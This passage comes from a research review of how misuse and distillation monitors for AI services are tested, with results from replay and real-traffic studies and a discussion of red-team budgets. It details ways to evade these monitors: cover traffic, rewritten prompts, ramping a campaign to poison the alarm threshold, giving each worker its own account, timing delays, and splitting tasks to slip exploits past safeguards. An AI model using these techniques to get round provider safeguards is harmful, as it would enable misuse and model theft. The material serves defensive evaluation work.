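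| Policy | One attempt | Two attempts | Five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword scorer | 8.75% | 98.75% | 100% |
| Prototype matcher | 0% | 98.88% | 100% |

A tester who allowed only one attempt would conclude that both monitors were excellent. But according to the theory, one-attempt results can't be this good when attack requests are indistinguishable from controls, so the first requests must have differed from the controls in some detectable way, probably in their wording. The prototype matcher's list of known pieces included the original attack requests but none of the controls, and the keyword scorer could separate the two groups almost perfectly. The retries used rewrites from the same process that produced the controls, which would have removed this difference.

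Retries made less difference when policies already let almost every attack through on the first attempt. On the unseen families, with about 11.6 controls for every attack request, each policy within the caps let through at least 99.43% of attacks with one attempt and all of them with two. The cumulative monitor stopped more attacks, with attack success rising from 37.86% with one attempt to 67.90% with five, but it blocked 16.3% of controls.

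Monitors did better when fewer harmless users wanted the same answers. With one control per attack request, the cumulative monitor limited attack success to 39.77% at one attempt, but success rose to 84.16% by the fifth. The prototype matcher limited attack success to 27.49% at one attempt, but only by blocking 17.43% of controls.

### Learning from ALLOW and BLOCK

In another experiment, attackers chose among profiles that each combined a way of wording requests, a way of using accounts and an amount of cover traffic. They saw only whether the service allowed or blocked each of their own requests.

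Sun and colleagues treated this as the problem of a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown odds. One standard solution, Thompson sampling, keeps a range of plausible pass rates for each profile. Before each request, it draws a rate at random from every range and uses the profile with the highest draw. The result then narrows that profile's range. An attacker using this method tries profiles with uncertain pass rates at first and gradually settles on one that works, without needing to know how the monitor computes its score.

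Across 3,072 test settings, an attacker who stayed with a fixed profile had a median success rate of 47.2%. An attacker using Thompson sampling reached 99.4%, and one who knew every profile's true pass rate in advance reached 99.8%. The Thompson sampling attacker came within one percentage point of the best fixed profile in 92.5% of settings with one attempt per piece, and in every setting with two or four attempts.

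The monitor could not adapt to the attacker or remember failed attempts. It was in the same state for every request, so the odds of success were steady and easy to estimate. Brown and colleagues' red-teamers faced a monitor that grouped their failed variants together, which would probably make learning slower and harder for an attacker.

Learning also helped the attacker very little against the actual monitors on unseen families. Compared with using a fresh account for each request, the learned profile changed attack success in 4 of 720 comparisons, and by less than one percentage point. The simple strategy had already succeeded almost everywhere the learned one could.

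### The 162 characters that looked like detection

The process that generated the controls left the same 162 characters at the start of all 11,393 of them, but none of the original attack requests began that way. A monitor could therefore tell the two groups apart by their opening text, without detecting any misuse.

The table shows the AUC of several scores. The last column gives their AUC after the researchers deleted the shared opening and the background text that followed it.

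| Score | Protected capabilities against background requests | Original attack requests against controls | Same comparison, template deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword scorer | 0.986 | 0.9999 | 0.489 |
| Granite Guardian | 0.723 | 0.659 | 0.499 |
| Cluster monitor | 0.969 | 0.998 | 0.502 |
| Cumulative monitor | 0.982 | 0.991 | 0.533 |
| Direct judge | 0.970 | 0.972 | 0.519 |
| Prototype matcher | Not measured | 0.9999 | 0.512 |

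Most of the scores did detect requests for protected capabilities, but with the role swaps they no longer appeared to separate an attacker's request from a harmless one for the same capability. Without the swaps, a developer could have published the keyword scorer as a nearly perfect detector of decomposition attacks.

The template had another effect that the swaps do not correct. The four policies with a judge model read only the first 400 characters of each request, but the background text alone typically ran to nearly 1,900. For 2,488 of the 2,491 controls in the main test, the judge read none of the actual request. Deleting the template corrected the scores in the table, but the attack success rates come from requests that still contained it, so those rates are weak evidence of how these four designs would perform if they read requests in full.

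Other datasets have this problem too. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained classifiers on 18 public datasets of malicious and harmless prompts. With a Llama model, the AUC was 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, but 0.912 when each dataset in turn was left out of training and used for testing. Across four models, testing on prompts from the training datasets overstated AUC by 8 to 16.5 percentage points. Another classifier identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time. Leaving a whole source out of training would expose a monitor that relies on clues to a prompt's source, provided the remaining sources do not share those clues.

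### How far the results carry

The tasks are all synthetic programming exercises, which makes success easy to check automatically. In other fields, an attacker may benefit from a partial answer or may be unable to tell that an answer is wrong. The main test also favours the monitors somewhat, because 13 of its 19 families of similar tasks appear in the training data. The unseen families avoid this overlap, but there are only 11 of them.

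The harmless users are constructed too. One model family wrote 11,172 of the 11,393 controls, and the researchers decided how to distribute the requests among accounts. The number of controls and their grouping both strongly affect the results, so the 97.64% is not a forecast for any real service. The retested monitors also received only requests and account information, while some of the original designs use the model's responses or tool activity too. The comparison is therefore a poor ranking of those designs, but the limits on the ideal defender still hold.

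The experiment counts new accounts but treats them as free, which is the assumption most favourable to the attacker. In the dense test on unseen families, an attack used an average of 3.45 accounts with no defence and 5.42 against the cumulative monitor with up to five attempts per piece.

Attackers could afford those numbers of accounts on many online platforms. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025), the average price of verifying a fake account by text message was $0.26 in the US, $0.10 in the UK and $4.93 in Japan. Verifying 5.42 accounts would therefore cost about $1.41, $0.54 and $26.72. These figures cover online platforms in general, and an AI provider may also require a payment card or an identity document. Verification can also fail, and with one large supplier only 21% of the researchers' attempts to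 verify US Facebook accounts worked.

An attacker may pay even less by reusing a phone number. If a number costs K and can verify m accounts, and each account has a further cost c, the cost per account falls from K + c to

K/m + c.

With K at $1, m at 5 and c at $0.10, the cost drops from $1.10 to $0.30. In *Identity Amortization*, Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) use published verification prices to calculate that assuming a separate number for each account overstates the attacker's cost by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. However, sharing a number also lets the provider link the accounts. Maleki and colleagues cite an earlier study of Google accounts in which 58% of the abusive accounts used numbers that supported five or more accounts. An attacker who shares numbers to save money may lose the unlinkable identities that the replay supplies for free.

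## Tests on logs of real traffic: what evasion costs the attacker

Sun and colleagues' replay used constructed harmless users. In two studies from late 2026, Khilar instead added simulated distillation campaigns to logs of real traffic, so the harmless users' behavior was real. Khilar also measured what attackers give up to avoid detection, using how much a copied model learns in the October study and how fast the campaign can run in the November study.

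### Finding accounts whose topics shift together

The October study uses WildChat and treats each IP address as an account. Khilar spread every campaign over 50 accounts that together sent about 1,640 queries a week, or about 33 each, the same as a typical active user.

Khilar's monitor looks for a group of accounts whose interests have moved in the same direction. It processes a week of traffic as follows:

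1. It converts each query into an embedding and combines an account's embeddings into a topic fingerprint.
2. It compares the fingerprint with what users in general asked about over the previous four weeks. The difference is like an arrow pointing towards the subjects that the account asked about unusually often.
3. It picks out the group of accounts whose arrows form the strongest shared pattern.
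4. It scores that group. The score is high if the accounts concentrate on a broad subject without sending many near-duplicates.
5. It raises an alarm if the score exceeds 99% of the scores from past weeks.

Cover traffic disrupts the third step. Suppose ten campaign accounts each have an arrow 6 units long towards maths, and one chemistry student has an arrow 10 units long towards chemistry. The original detector rates a pattern by adding up squared lengths, so it picks the campaign, which rates 10 × 6² = 360, over the student, who rates 10² = 100. If half of every campaign account's queries are cover traffic, the campaign's arrows shrink to 3 units and its rating falls to 10 × 3² = 90, so the detector picks the student instead.

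Khilar's most robust detector makes all the arrows the same length and ignores each account's agreement with itself, which is called hollowing. Each of the ten campaign accounts agrees with the other nine, so it rates 9 with or without cover traffic. The student agrees with no other account and rates 0. Real arrows are noisy, so cover traffic still makes the shared direction harder to detect, but it no longer lets the student's activity mask the campaign.

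### Results on 17 untouched weeks

Khilar developed the detectors on one part of the log, testing them repeatedly on the same 24 weeks. Khilar then froze the code and ran it once on 17 later weeks not used in the design. Each test used a sample of 64 to 252 accounts from one week, with and without the campaign. A detection counted only if the detector raised an alarm with the campaign present but not without it.

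The multi-group detector in the table is a variant of the hollowed detector. It scores up to 20 groups a week and keeps the highest score. The last row gives the false-positive rate per sample.

| What Khilar added to the sample | Original detector | Hollowed detector | Multi-group detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisguised campaign | 86% | 100% | 97% |
| Campaign with half cover traffic | 0% | 57% | 0% |
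| Campaign built from real users' prompts | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Harmless benchmarking from ten accounts | 87% | 100% | 97% |
| Harmless benchmarking from three accounts | 88% | 34% | 93% |
| Nothing | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |

Per-account monitors, which Khilar tried only on the development weeks, caught at most 1% of the campaigns. On padded campaigns, the hollowed detector caught 50% to 57% across three random versions of the campaign, 89% with a different embedding model, and 96% when it ran on all of a week's active accounts instead of a sample.

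The detectors ranked differently on the later weeks, which were not used in development. On the development weeks, the multi-group detector caught 36% to 42% of padded campaigns and the hollowed detector caught 44% to 48%, so a provider might reasonably have chosen either. On the later weeks, the multi-group detector caught none.

Khilar also wrote down predictions before each experiment. Of the 184 in the October study, 75 held, 30 held partly, 74 failed and 5 could not be tested. Publishing so many failures makes it less likely that Khilar reported only the flattering results, but no outside party recorded when the predictions were made.

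Seventeen weeks is a small sample, even with many tests per week. On the development weeks, the hollowed detector raised no false alarms in 960 samples. If those samples were independent, the true rate would be below about 0.3% per sample with 95% confidence. But they came from only 24 weeks, and samples from the same week share homework deadlines and news. If each week counts as one sample, the upper limit is about 12%. By the same reasoning, a detector that catches a campaign in all 17 weeks could have a true detection rate as low as 84%.

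The false-alarm rate of an older detector depended heavily on the choice of harmless traffic. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, compare a batch of queries with past harmless ones and flag it if the overall mix of topics differs. In their own test, the method flagged 0.3% of harmless batches. When Khilar ran it on the development weeks, with a threshold meant to give 1%, it flagged 11.6% of harmless samples. Liu and colleagues drew the harmless test queries and the reference queries at random from the same collections, so their harmless traffic didn't drift from month to month as real traffic does.

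### What a hidden campaign still learns

A detection rate doesn't show whether a disguised campaign is still worth running. Khilar therefore trained a small model, SmolLM2-360M, on the questions and answers that each campaign would have collected, and tested it on 400 school maths problems. The model solved 3.5% of them before training. The table shows how many percentage points its score rose with 3,000 queries.

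| Campaign | How often the hollowed detector caught it | Gain | Share of the undisguised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisguised | 100% | 10.4 points | 100% |
| Half cover traffic | 50% to 57% | 7.6 points | 73% |
| Problems rewritten to sound like real users | Almost never (development weeks) | 4.4 points | 42% |
| Real users' prompts, with extra maths | At most 4% | 2.2 points | 21% |

No campaign that evaded every detector kept more than 42% of the gain from an undisguised campaign. A shortage of prompts that were both useful and convincing limited these campaigns. Khilar had a small language model rewrite 5,000 maths problems in the style of WildChat users, and a classifier accepted only 395 of them as user-like. After Khilar reweighted the rewrites to match real prompts, the campaign was equivalent to one with only about 151 distinct prompts.

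That shortage may not last, because the rewriting model had 1.5 billion parameters and a current frontier model would probably write far more convincing prompts. A company that relays its own customers' requests, as Moonshot did, doesn't need to write any. The 42% is also imprecise, since a gain of 4.4 points is about 18 problems out of 400, and an accuracy near 8% on that many problems has a standard error of about 1.3 points.

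Cover traffic reduces the gain from large campaigns by a smaller share than the gain from small ones. The cover queries did not improve the model, so a padded campaign gained about as much as an undisguised one with half as many queries. Padding reduced the gain by 48% at 1,000 queries but by only 24% at 10,000, because additional data helps less as the campaign grows. An attacker can also make up for the loss by buying more queries. The padded campaign of 10,000 queries gained 12.1 points, more than the undisguised campaign of 3,000.

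Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that its defences cut the data distillers harvest by around 90% to 99%. Because of the same diminishing returns, what the attacker learns may fall by a smaller percentage. In Khilar's experiment, a campaign of 1,000 queries collected 90% less data than one of 10,000, but its gain was only 53% lower (7.5 points instead of 15.9). The two results aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic's figure concerns the model's reasoning and Khilar's concerns ordinary answers.

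Hiding sometimes doesn't reduce the attacker's gains. A slightly larger model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, gained 9.8 points from 100 maths queries and no more from 900, and cover traffic made no measurable difference. Khilar explains this by saying that the model already had the skill and only had to learn how to present its answers. The 42% limit therefore applies to attackers whose own model lacks the skill they want to copy.

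The hollowed detector typically flagged the undisguised campaign after its first week, but by then the student model had gained 8.8 points, over half of what it gained from 10,000 queries. Padded campaigns also typically triggered their first alarm after a week, when the student had gained 5.6 points. Detecting campaigns this quickly also leads to false alarms, because a small weekly false-positive rate adds up. About a quarter of runs without a campaign produced an alarm within 16 weeks. With the original detector, a stricter rule that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1% took three weeks to flag undisguised campaigns, and by then the student had gained 12.7 points. Khilar did not measure how long the hollowed detector would take under that rule.

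### Where the content monitor breaks down

The most damaging attack was to grow the campaign gradually during the weeks used to set the alarm threshold. This cut the hollowed detector's detection rate from 98% to 32%, the original detector's from 80% to 2%, and the multi-group detector's from 89% to zero. The threshold is the score that 99% of past samples stay below, so in a history of 1,000 samples the attacker needs to contaminate only a little over ten to move it. A longer history gives little protection, because the attacker still needs to contaminate only 1% of it.

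An attacker that ramps up steadily gives up about half the queries it could otherwise have sent in those weeks, and some attackers can't wait. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic within 24 hours when Anthropic released a new model, and a lab in such a hurry would probably not spend two months building up. A provider can also keep an old, uncontaminated reference beside the current one. In the development weeks, this raised the original detector's catch rate on ramped campaigns from 12% to 44%, but produced false alarms in 5.2% of samples.

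Harmless benchmarking on a single subject sets off the monitor as reliably as distillation does. The matched control for a campaign seeking maths answers was a company testing a model on a standard set of maths problems from ten accounts, and the hollowed detector flagged it every time. Benchmarking across many subjects triggered the original detector in only 2% to 7% of development weeks. The monitor responds to a shared shift in topic, whatever the reason for it. Its 1.9% false-positive rate was measured on a consumer chat log to which Khilar had added no benchmarking, so the rate could be much higher on a service with many business customers.

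A third failure occurs when attackers make up a small share of the traffic. Campaign accounts were 14% to 50% of the accounts in the main tests, but 50 campaign accounts on a service with 100,000 accounts would be only 0.05%. When the share was 2.5% or below, Khilar found no detector that both caught campaigns and kept false alarms near the intended rate. Similarly, Liu and colleagues' detector caught every batch in which attackers sent at least a quarter of the queries, but only 59% of batches in which they sent 5%.

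In larger populations, the original detector failed mostly because it picked the wrong accounts. When Khilar gave it the campaign's own accounts to score, they still exceeded the threshold at every size tested. This suggests the method is better used to find the rest of a campaign when some of its accounts are already known. Starting from 30% of a campaign's accounts, Khilar could recover 96% to 100% of the whole campaign by adding the accounts whose topics moved most closely with theirs. That test assumed the provider knew the campaign's size, and Khilar set the thresholds using the test data.

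The log limits all these results. Treating each IP address as an account can combine a household into one account or split one person who uses several networks into several. Khilar also excluded accounts with few queries, where a patient attacker would hide. Coordination among harmless users also varies over time. The strongest shared pattern among real accounts was 1.14 times as strong as in shuffled traffic during the development weeks, but 2.22 times as strong during the untouched weeks. A provider would have to measure this coordination on its own logs before trusting any of the detection rates above.

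### How timing reveals shared software

In the November study, Khilar assumes that another alarm has already identified part of a campaign and asks whether the timing of requests and answers can reveal the rest.

An attacker's software usually has several workers, each of which sends a request, waits for the full answer and then sends another. A component called a dispatcher decides which account each request goes through. Because there are only so many workers, the accounts end up taking turns. Khilar measures this with the ratio

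R = variance of the total number of requests in progress / sum of the variances for each account.

Suppose one worker is always busy and alternates between two accounts. Each account is in use half the time, so its variance is 0.25. But exactly one request is always in progress, so the total never varies and R is 0 / 0.5 = 0. For two unrelated people who are each busy half the time, the total variance would be 0.5 and R would be 1. Other dispatchers leave different traces. For example, if the software works through a fixed list of accounts, neighbours on the list tend to be busy at overlapping times.

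Starting from a few known accounts, the method ranks all other accounts by how well they fit with the known ones. An account fits well if, for example, it is busy when the known accounts are idle, or starts a request just after one of their answers ends. To choose between such clues, the method sets aside each known account in turn and checks which clue would have found it.

Khilar tested this on a small live service with 742 accounts and on logs from Chutes, a public platform for running AI models. The Chutes logs cover three separate hours, with 1,611 to 3,069 active accounts in each. Khilar used one hour for development and held back the other two until the code was frozen. Given 20% of a group's accounts, the method ranked the rest with an AUC of 0.92 to 1.00 within 20 minutes for four kinds of dispatcher. For other kinds, the AUC was 0.64 to 0.81 on the live service.

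These AUCs are high, but a large service has so many harmless accounts that many will still rank above the attacker's. With an AUC of 0.95 and 3,000 harmless accounts, an average of 150 rank above each campaign account. One of the four groups that the method recovered so well was also a simulated legitimate company that spread its work over ten accounts. The ranking can therefore help investigators choose which accounts to examine, but it isn't sufficient grounds for banning them.

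The Chutes logs contained real examples of shared software too. In one hour, the frozen detector found 46 accounts that had each completed between 183 and 191 requests. If the software had assigned requests at random, the counts would typically have varied by about 14 either way, so it was almost certainly assigning them to the accounts in turn. Nobody outside the platform knows whether a reseller, a business or an attacker was running the software.

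Khilar locked 68 predictions in advance for the November study, and 52 were correct. One incorrect prediction was that the detector could find a planted campaign among all the accounts without a starting point. The detector missed the campaign in all three hours.

### What it costs to hide the timing

Khilar then simulated an attacker that had full knowledge of the detectors and chose how to assign requests to 40 accounts. The simulation used real background traffic from the two held-out hours. The attacker counted as evading detection if none of the timing statistics stood out and the ranking from known accounts was poor.

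The table shows the highest speed an evading attacker could reach, as a share of its speed if it simply rotated through the accounts.

| Attacker's circumstances | Speed kept, first held-out hour | Speed kept, second held-out hour |
|---|---|---|
| Loose quotas, 8 workers | 106% | 98% |
| Tight quotas, 8 workers | 55% | 61% |
| Tight quotas, 40 workers | 87% | 83% |

The best method in every case was to give each worker its own account, which in theory leaves no trace in the timing. With eight workers, 32 of the 40 accounts go unused. That doesn't matter while each account's quota is large enough to keep its worker busy. When quotas are tight, the eight accounts run out of quota, whereas an attacker who rotated accounts could switch to the others. A campaign that would have taken ten weeks then takes 16 to 18.

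An attacker can avoid most of this slowdown by running more workers, which are easy to add because they are only parts of a program. How much evasion slows the attacker therefore depends on whether the provider can limit the attacker's simultaneous requests across accounts it cannot link.

In these tests, detectors given exactly the 40 accounts in the campaign still recognised the rotation when attackers added the longest random delays, which reduced the attackers' speed by 35% to 51%. A real provider would first have to identify those accounts, and much shorter delays made this difficult by lowering the ranking's AUC from 0.91–0.97 to 0.69. The search without a starting point had also failed, so a rotating attacker might escape detection while losing less speed than the table implies.

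The provider can also use delays to link accounts. Khilar held back the ends of randomly chosen answers by a fraction of a second and checked whether requests on other accounts also started late. When the attacker used ordinary rotation software, this linked the accounts very reliably and slowed answers by only 76 milliseconds on average. The attacker could defeat it by adding short random delays.

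An attacker who hid from both kinds of monitor, by using the rewritten maths prompts and one account per worker, would keep about 42% of the gain and would need 1.6 to 1.8 times as long if quotas were tight and there were few workers. This estimate is rough because Khilar measured the two effects on different logs.

### From distillation to other misuse

Both studies concern campaigns that send many requests, and the results would not carry over easily to a small decomposition attack. The treasure-hunt contestant's four questions share little content that the content monitor or Brown and colleagues' clustering could use to link them. Timing does not depend on subject, but four requests would provide very little timing data. Even in larger attacks, detection depends on how the software uses accounts. When Khilar simulated AI agents that each kept one account for a whole episode of work, the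 ranking did no better than chance. Brown and colleagues' distributed agent attack, in which every worker has its own account, may look much the same.

Evasion is also much easier for such attackers. A distiller who makes half their traffic harmless has to pay for thousands of extra queries, while the contestant only has to come up with four. Slowing to 55% of full speed adds weeks to a distillation campaign but perhaps only a few minutes to the treasure hunt.

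The measure of yield also doesn't transfer directly to decomposition attacks, because the attacker needs every answer to complete the task. To measure how much evasion hinders these attacks, testers would need to count how many whole tasks the attacker still completes after disguising the requests.

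## How red-team budgets are set and reported

Testers who count completed tasks also have to decide how much time, money and information to give the attacker. AI companies and government institutes already decide this for their red teams, the people and programs that attack safeguards to find weaknesses. Their published tests mostly look for jailbreaks within one conversation, but tests of account-level and cross-account monitors will probably use the same budget rules.

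### Who attacks, and with what

In 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute published *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, a five-step plan for testing safeguards. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) applies the plan to an imaginary developer. The developer specifies the attacker and the harm to prevent in the first step and describes the safeguards in the second. The third and fourth steps cover the testing, and in the fifth the developer argues from the results that the risk is low enough. The first step largely determines the red team's budget. In this example the attacker is a novice with less than $30,000, so the red team needs at least the resources such a person would have.

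Anthropic has published detailed rules for its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) used the programme to test four versions of a system that blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The final version reads each answer in the context of the conversation, so its accumulation unit is the conversation. Participants had sample questions and grading criteria, and attacked the system through an API. They made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours. The maximum reward in these campaigns was $25,000 to $35,000.

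Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes both automated and human attackers. The automated attacker is a language model without safeguards. It can call the guarded model up to 400 times, is shown which calls the safeguards block, and can rewind to an earlier point to try something else. A program checks whether the attacker achieved a specific goal, such as encrypting a directory of files. Anthropic ran this test eight times per model. After changing the tasks, it reran the test on older models to keep the scores comparable. Among the outside testers, Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests, while 10a Labs ran over 6,700 prompts.

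OpenAI reports results from its multi-turn jailbreak tests of GPT-6 Astra for a range of attempt budgets. With a budget of n attempts, the model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. In OpenAI's fixed tests, half of the prompts came from an attacking model that the company had not used to generate training data. This makes it harder for a model to score well just by learning one attacker's patterns.

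### How counting rules change the headline

Participants in Anthropic's bounty had to find one method that would get detailed answers to eight questions. Language models graded each answer against a list of points. An answer passed if it earned at least half the score of a model without safeguards, and a method that produced passing answers to more than five questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

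If a method's answers score 90%, 80%, 75%, 60%, 55%, 52%, 45% and 30% as high as the unguarded model's, the method's result depends on the pass mark.

| Pass mark | Questions passed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8 | Works on every question |
| 50% | 6 | High-risk vulnerability |
| 75% | 3 | No high-risk vulnerability |

The paper's main result is that nobody found a method that succeeded on all eight questions against the final system. One participant found a method that succeeded on at least six. A footnote defines a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on a majority of the questions, and by that definition the final system arguably had one.

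The four systems received different amounts of testing, so Cunningham and colleagues compare them by the number of high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 |
| Single classifier that reads whole exchanges | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 |
| Two-stage classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 |
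| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 |

The final system has the lowest rate, but one more discovery would have given it the highest of the three newer systems. If it were no better than the previous generation, testers would find about 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries on average, but they would still find one or none about 12% of the time, assuming discoveries are independent.

A query is also a poor unit of effort. Suppose a tester finds one jailbreak in 1,000 queries, and someone else's script then sends 99,000 useless ones. The rate falls from 1 jailbreak per thousand queries to 0.01, although the system is as easy to break as before.

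Cunningham and colleagues count only the queries of people who had more than 5% of their queries refused. They use this filter to exclude participants who may have joined for the free access, whose ordinary queries would make the system look safer. But a skilled attacker who splits a task may also trigger few refusals. If 30 of that attacker's 1,000 queries are refused, none of the 1,000 are counted. The filter may suit a search for jailbreaks, but in a test of a stateful monitor it could exclude the attackers who matter most.

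The paper also measures time in two ways. The researchers estimated the 1,736 hours from activity logs, while participants reported how long each successful method took to develop. The final system had one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find, so 30 hours is both its minimum and its mean. That is the longest minimum of the four systems, but the two-stage system had a longer mean, at 33 hours. Cunningham and colleagues prefer the rate per query partly because discovery times depend more on how much testing each system receives.

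The paper does not give the number of participants. If 170 people had each worked about ten hours, perhaps none of them would have reached the 30 hours that the successful attack needed. Seventeen people working about 100 hours each would be a much harder test with the same total hours.

Rewards influence what participants look for. For the last two systems, Anthropic paid more for methods that worked on every question and less for narrower ones, so participants had little reason to perfect an attack on a single task. If the successful attack on the final system had earned the full $35,000 and nobody else had earned anything, the programme would have paid about $20 per logged hour, which may be too little to attract some experts. No bounty participant found a method that worked on all eight questions in the two-stage system, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks with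 substantial effort and automated tools.

Anthropic also changed the guarded model between some campaigns, replaced four of the eight questions and gave later participants more guidance. These changes may partly explain the differences between the systems' scores.

### When a split task counts as a success

Trajectory Labs attacked Fable 5.1 on tasks that required a working exploit for a publicly known software flaw. It reported 11 possible breaks. In one, the model had only found and repaired the flaw, which Anthropic allows. In the other ten, the testers had split the task into requests that Anthropic's rules allow, such as explanations, repairs and small general-purpose tools. Four of these ten sessions produced a working exploit, with a weaker model supplying the critical steps.

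Anthropic mainly reports that the testers obtained no working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone and found no universal jailbreak. Both statements are compatible with four successful decomposition attacks. Sun and colleagues would count such an attack as a success, provided the weaker model could not complete the task alone.

Anthropic expects that less capable models could produce comparable results unaided. It could measure the misuse uplift by giving the weaker model the same tasks and the same human help, but no access to Fable 5.1. The sessions show that splitting can get useful material past the safeguards, but the size of the uplift will be unknown until someone reports that comparison.

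Anthropic rates a jailbreak's severity by four properties:

- how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have;
- how many different tasks it works on;
- how much human effort it takes to turn into an attack;
- how easily an attacker could find it.

The split tasks would score low on the second and third, because each approach suited only its own task and needed a lot of manual work. Scoring this way is sensible for deciding which jailbreaks to fix first. But an account-level monitor is supposed to catch people who put a lot of work into one task, so its testers need to count such successes even when they rate them as less severe.

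Companies and outsiders can also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, a hacker claimed to have broken Fable 5 shortly after its launch in June 2026, and Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak. Anthropic has since begun developing a shared severity standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

### Whether testers can lose their accounts

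A real attacker who keeps triggering a monitor may lose the account. Neither Cunningham and colleagues nor Anthropic, in its write-up of the Fable 5.1 tests, says whether testers could be banned. Anthropic probably turned off bans for the bounty, because the people in the query count had more than 5% of their queries refused, and successful attacks often took tens of hours. OpenAI runs its multi-turn tests directly on the model, so there are no accounts to ban. Yet OpenAI lists bans, refusals and blocks among the measures it relies on to slow people who probe its models for dangerous biological and chemical information.

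Not enforcing bans during a test can make it more efficient. Clymer and colleagues point out that red-teamers who constantly lose their accounts spend less time looking for weaknesses, which makes the results more volatile. They propose telling testers when they would have lost an account, letting them continue, and adding a penalty to their recorded time. A separate team would estimate the penalty by trying to get past the provider's identity checks.

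This works well for a stateless classifier, but with an account-level monitor, a ban also changes the history available to the monitor. A banned attacker who opens a new account starts with an empty history, while a tester who continues on the old account still has every earlier flag. Adding hours to the tester's total does not correct for this difference, so the test organisers would also have to give the tester a fresh account after each simulated ban.

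### Budgets side by side

The table compares budgets from tests in which the attacker adapted or prepared specifically for the defence. "Not modelled" means the test design had no such feature. In the BSD row, the 12 calls apply to attacks on the guarded model, while the other entries describe the separate test of the account-level monitor.

| Test | Knowledge of the defence | Attempts | Accounts | Retries after a block | Bans | Defence frozen |
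|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSD, Brown and colleagues | Expects a limited buffer | 12 calls per task | One, fully linked | None | Later requests denied after a flag | Yes |
| Cross-account exercise, Brown and colleagues | Full, with live scores | Over 100,000 in total | 1,159 free user IDs | Yes, and could clear the monitor's memory | None reported | No |
| Prompt-injection search, Nasr and colleagues | Design, and live scores for filters | Up to 800 per task | Not modelled | Within the 800 | Not modelled | Yes |
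| AI contests, Jain and colleagues | Replies and scoring feedback | 15 rounds | Not modelled | Up to 14 | Not modelled | Yes |
| Rewritten transcripts, Pramod and colleagues | Where and why the monitor flagged | 5 per transcript | Not modelled | Up to 4 | Not modelled | Yes |
| Replay, Sun and colleagues | ALLOW/BLOCK decisions | Up to 5 per piece | New ones free | Up to 4 per piece | Not modelled | Yes |
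| Content monitor, Khilar | Design of the detectors | About 1,640 queries a week | 50 | None | Not modelled | Yes, for the final test |
| Timing monitor, Khilar | Full | Limited by account quotas | 40 | None | Not modelled | Yes |
| Final classifier, Cunningham and colleagues | Refusals and grading criteria | About 198,000 in total | Not reported | Yes | Not reported | Not reported |
| Automated attacker, Anthropic | Which calls were blocked | 400 calls | Not reported | Yes, with rewinding | Not reported | Not reported |
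| Trajectory Labs, Anthropic | Not reported | Over 6,500 in total | Not reported | Yes | Not reported | Not reported |
| Multi-turn tests, OpenAI | The model's answers | A range | Not modelled | Up to the full budget | Not modelled | Yes |

Attempt counts are hard to compare because some are limits per task and others are totals for a whole group. An attacker with 800 attempts at one task may have a larger budget than one of many testers who share 198,000 attempts.

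None of the tests reports the price of a new account, although in their 2019 image-classifier study, Chen and colleagues had already counted the accounts an attack would use up.

### What a report on a stateful monitor needs

A single success rate can describe very different defences. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. After 20 attempts at each request, an attacker's success rate against Astra could be 8.5% if repeating a request never helps, or 83% if attempts are independent. Distinguishing these cases requires a curve of success rate against number of attempts.

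A report on a stateful monitor should also include curves for the number of accounts and the hours of work. Clymer and colleagues draw a separate curve for each red-teamer, which shows whether one expert or the whole group produced the successes. In the cross-account exercise, a curve of completed tasks against the number of user IDs would be far more informative than the total of 1,159.

A red-team report should state the unit over which the monitor accumulates evidence, such as a conversation or an account, which of the tester's requests the monitor could link, and whether its records were kept between attempts. Rewinding a conversation may give the tester a fresh start against a conversation-level monitor, but an account-level monitor should still have a record of the abandoned attempt.

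The unit over which a monitor accumulates evidence can depend on how customers connect to the model. OpenAI has a separate monitor for AI agents that act against their users' instructions. This monitor cannot assemble a complete record for some API requests because they carry no lasting conversation identifier. A test through the chat interface could therefore overstate how well such a monitor works through the API.

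A red-team report should also describe what the system does after it blocks a request, how quickly it does so, and how much of this the tester can see. On most interfaces, when Fable 5.1's classifiers flag a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead, so counting every answer as a success would overstate how well the attacker did.

A red-team report should also give the price of a new account and the time needed to open one. University of Cambridge researchers found that a text-message verification costs an average of $0.26 in the US. At that price, the 1,159 accounts in the cross-account exercise would cost about $300. If each account needed a convincing identity that cost $50, the total would be about $58,000.

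Finally, the report needs to include the false-positive rate for matched controls at the threshold the attackers faced. Cunningham and colleagues' final system refused 0.05% of production queries, but nearly all production traffic presumably had nothing to do with weapons. The researchers found that one component, a classifier that reads the model's internal activations, flagged harmless scientific requests more often than a separate classifier model did, but they do not say how often.

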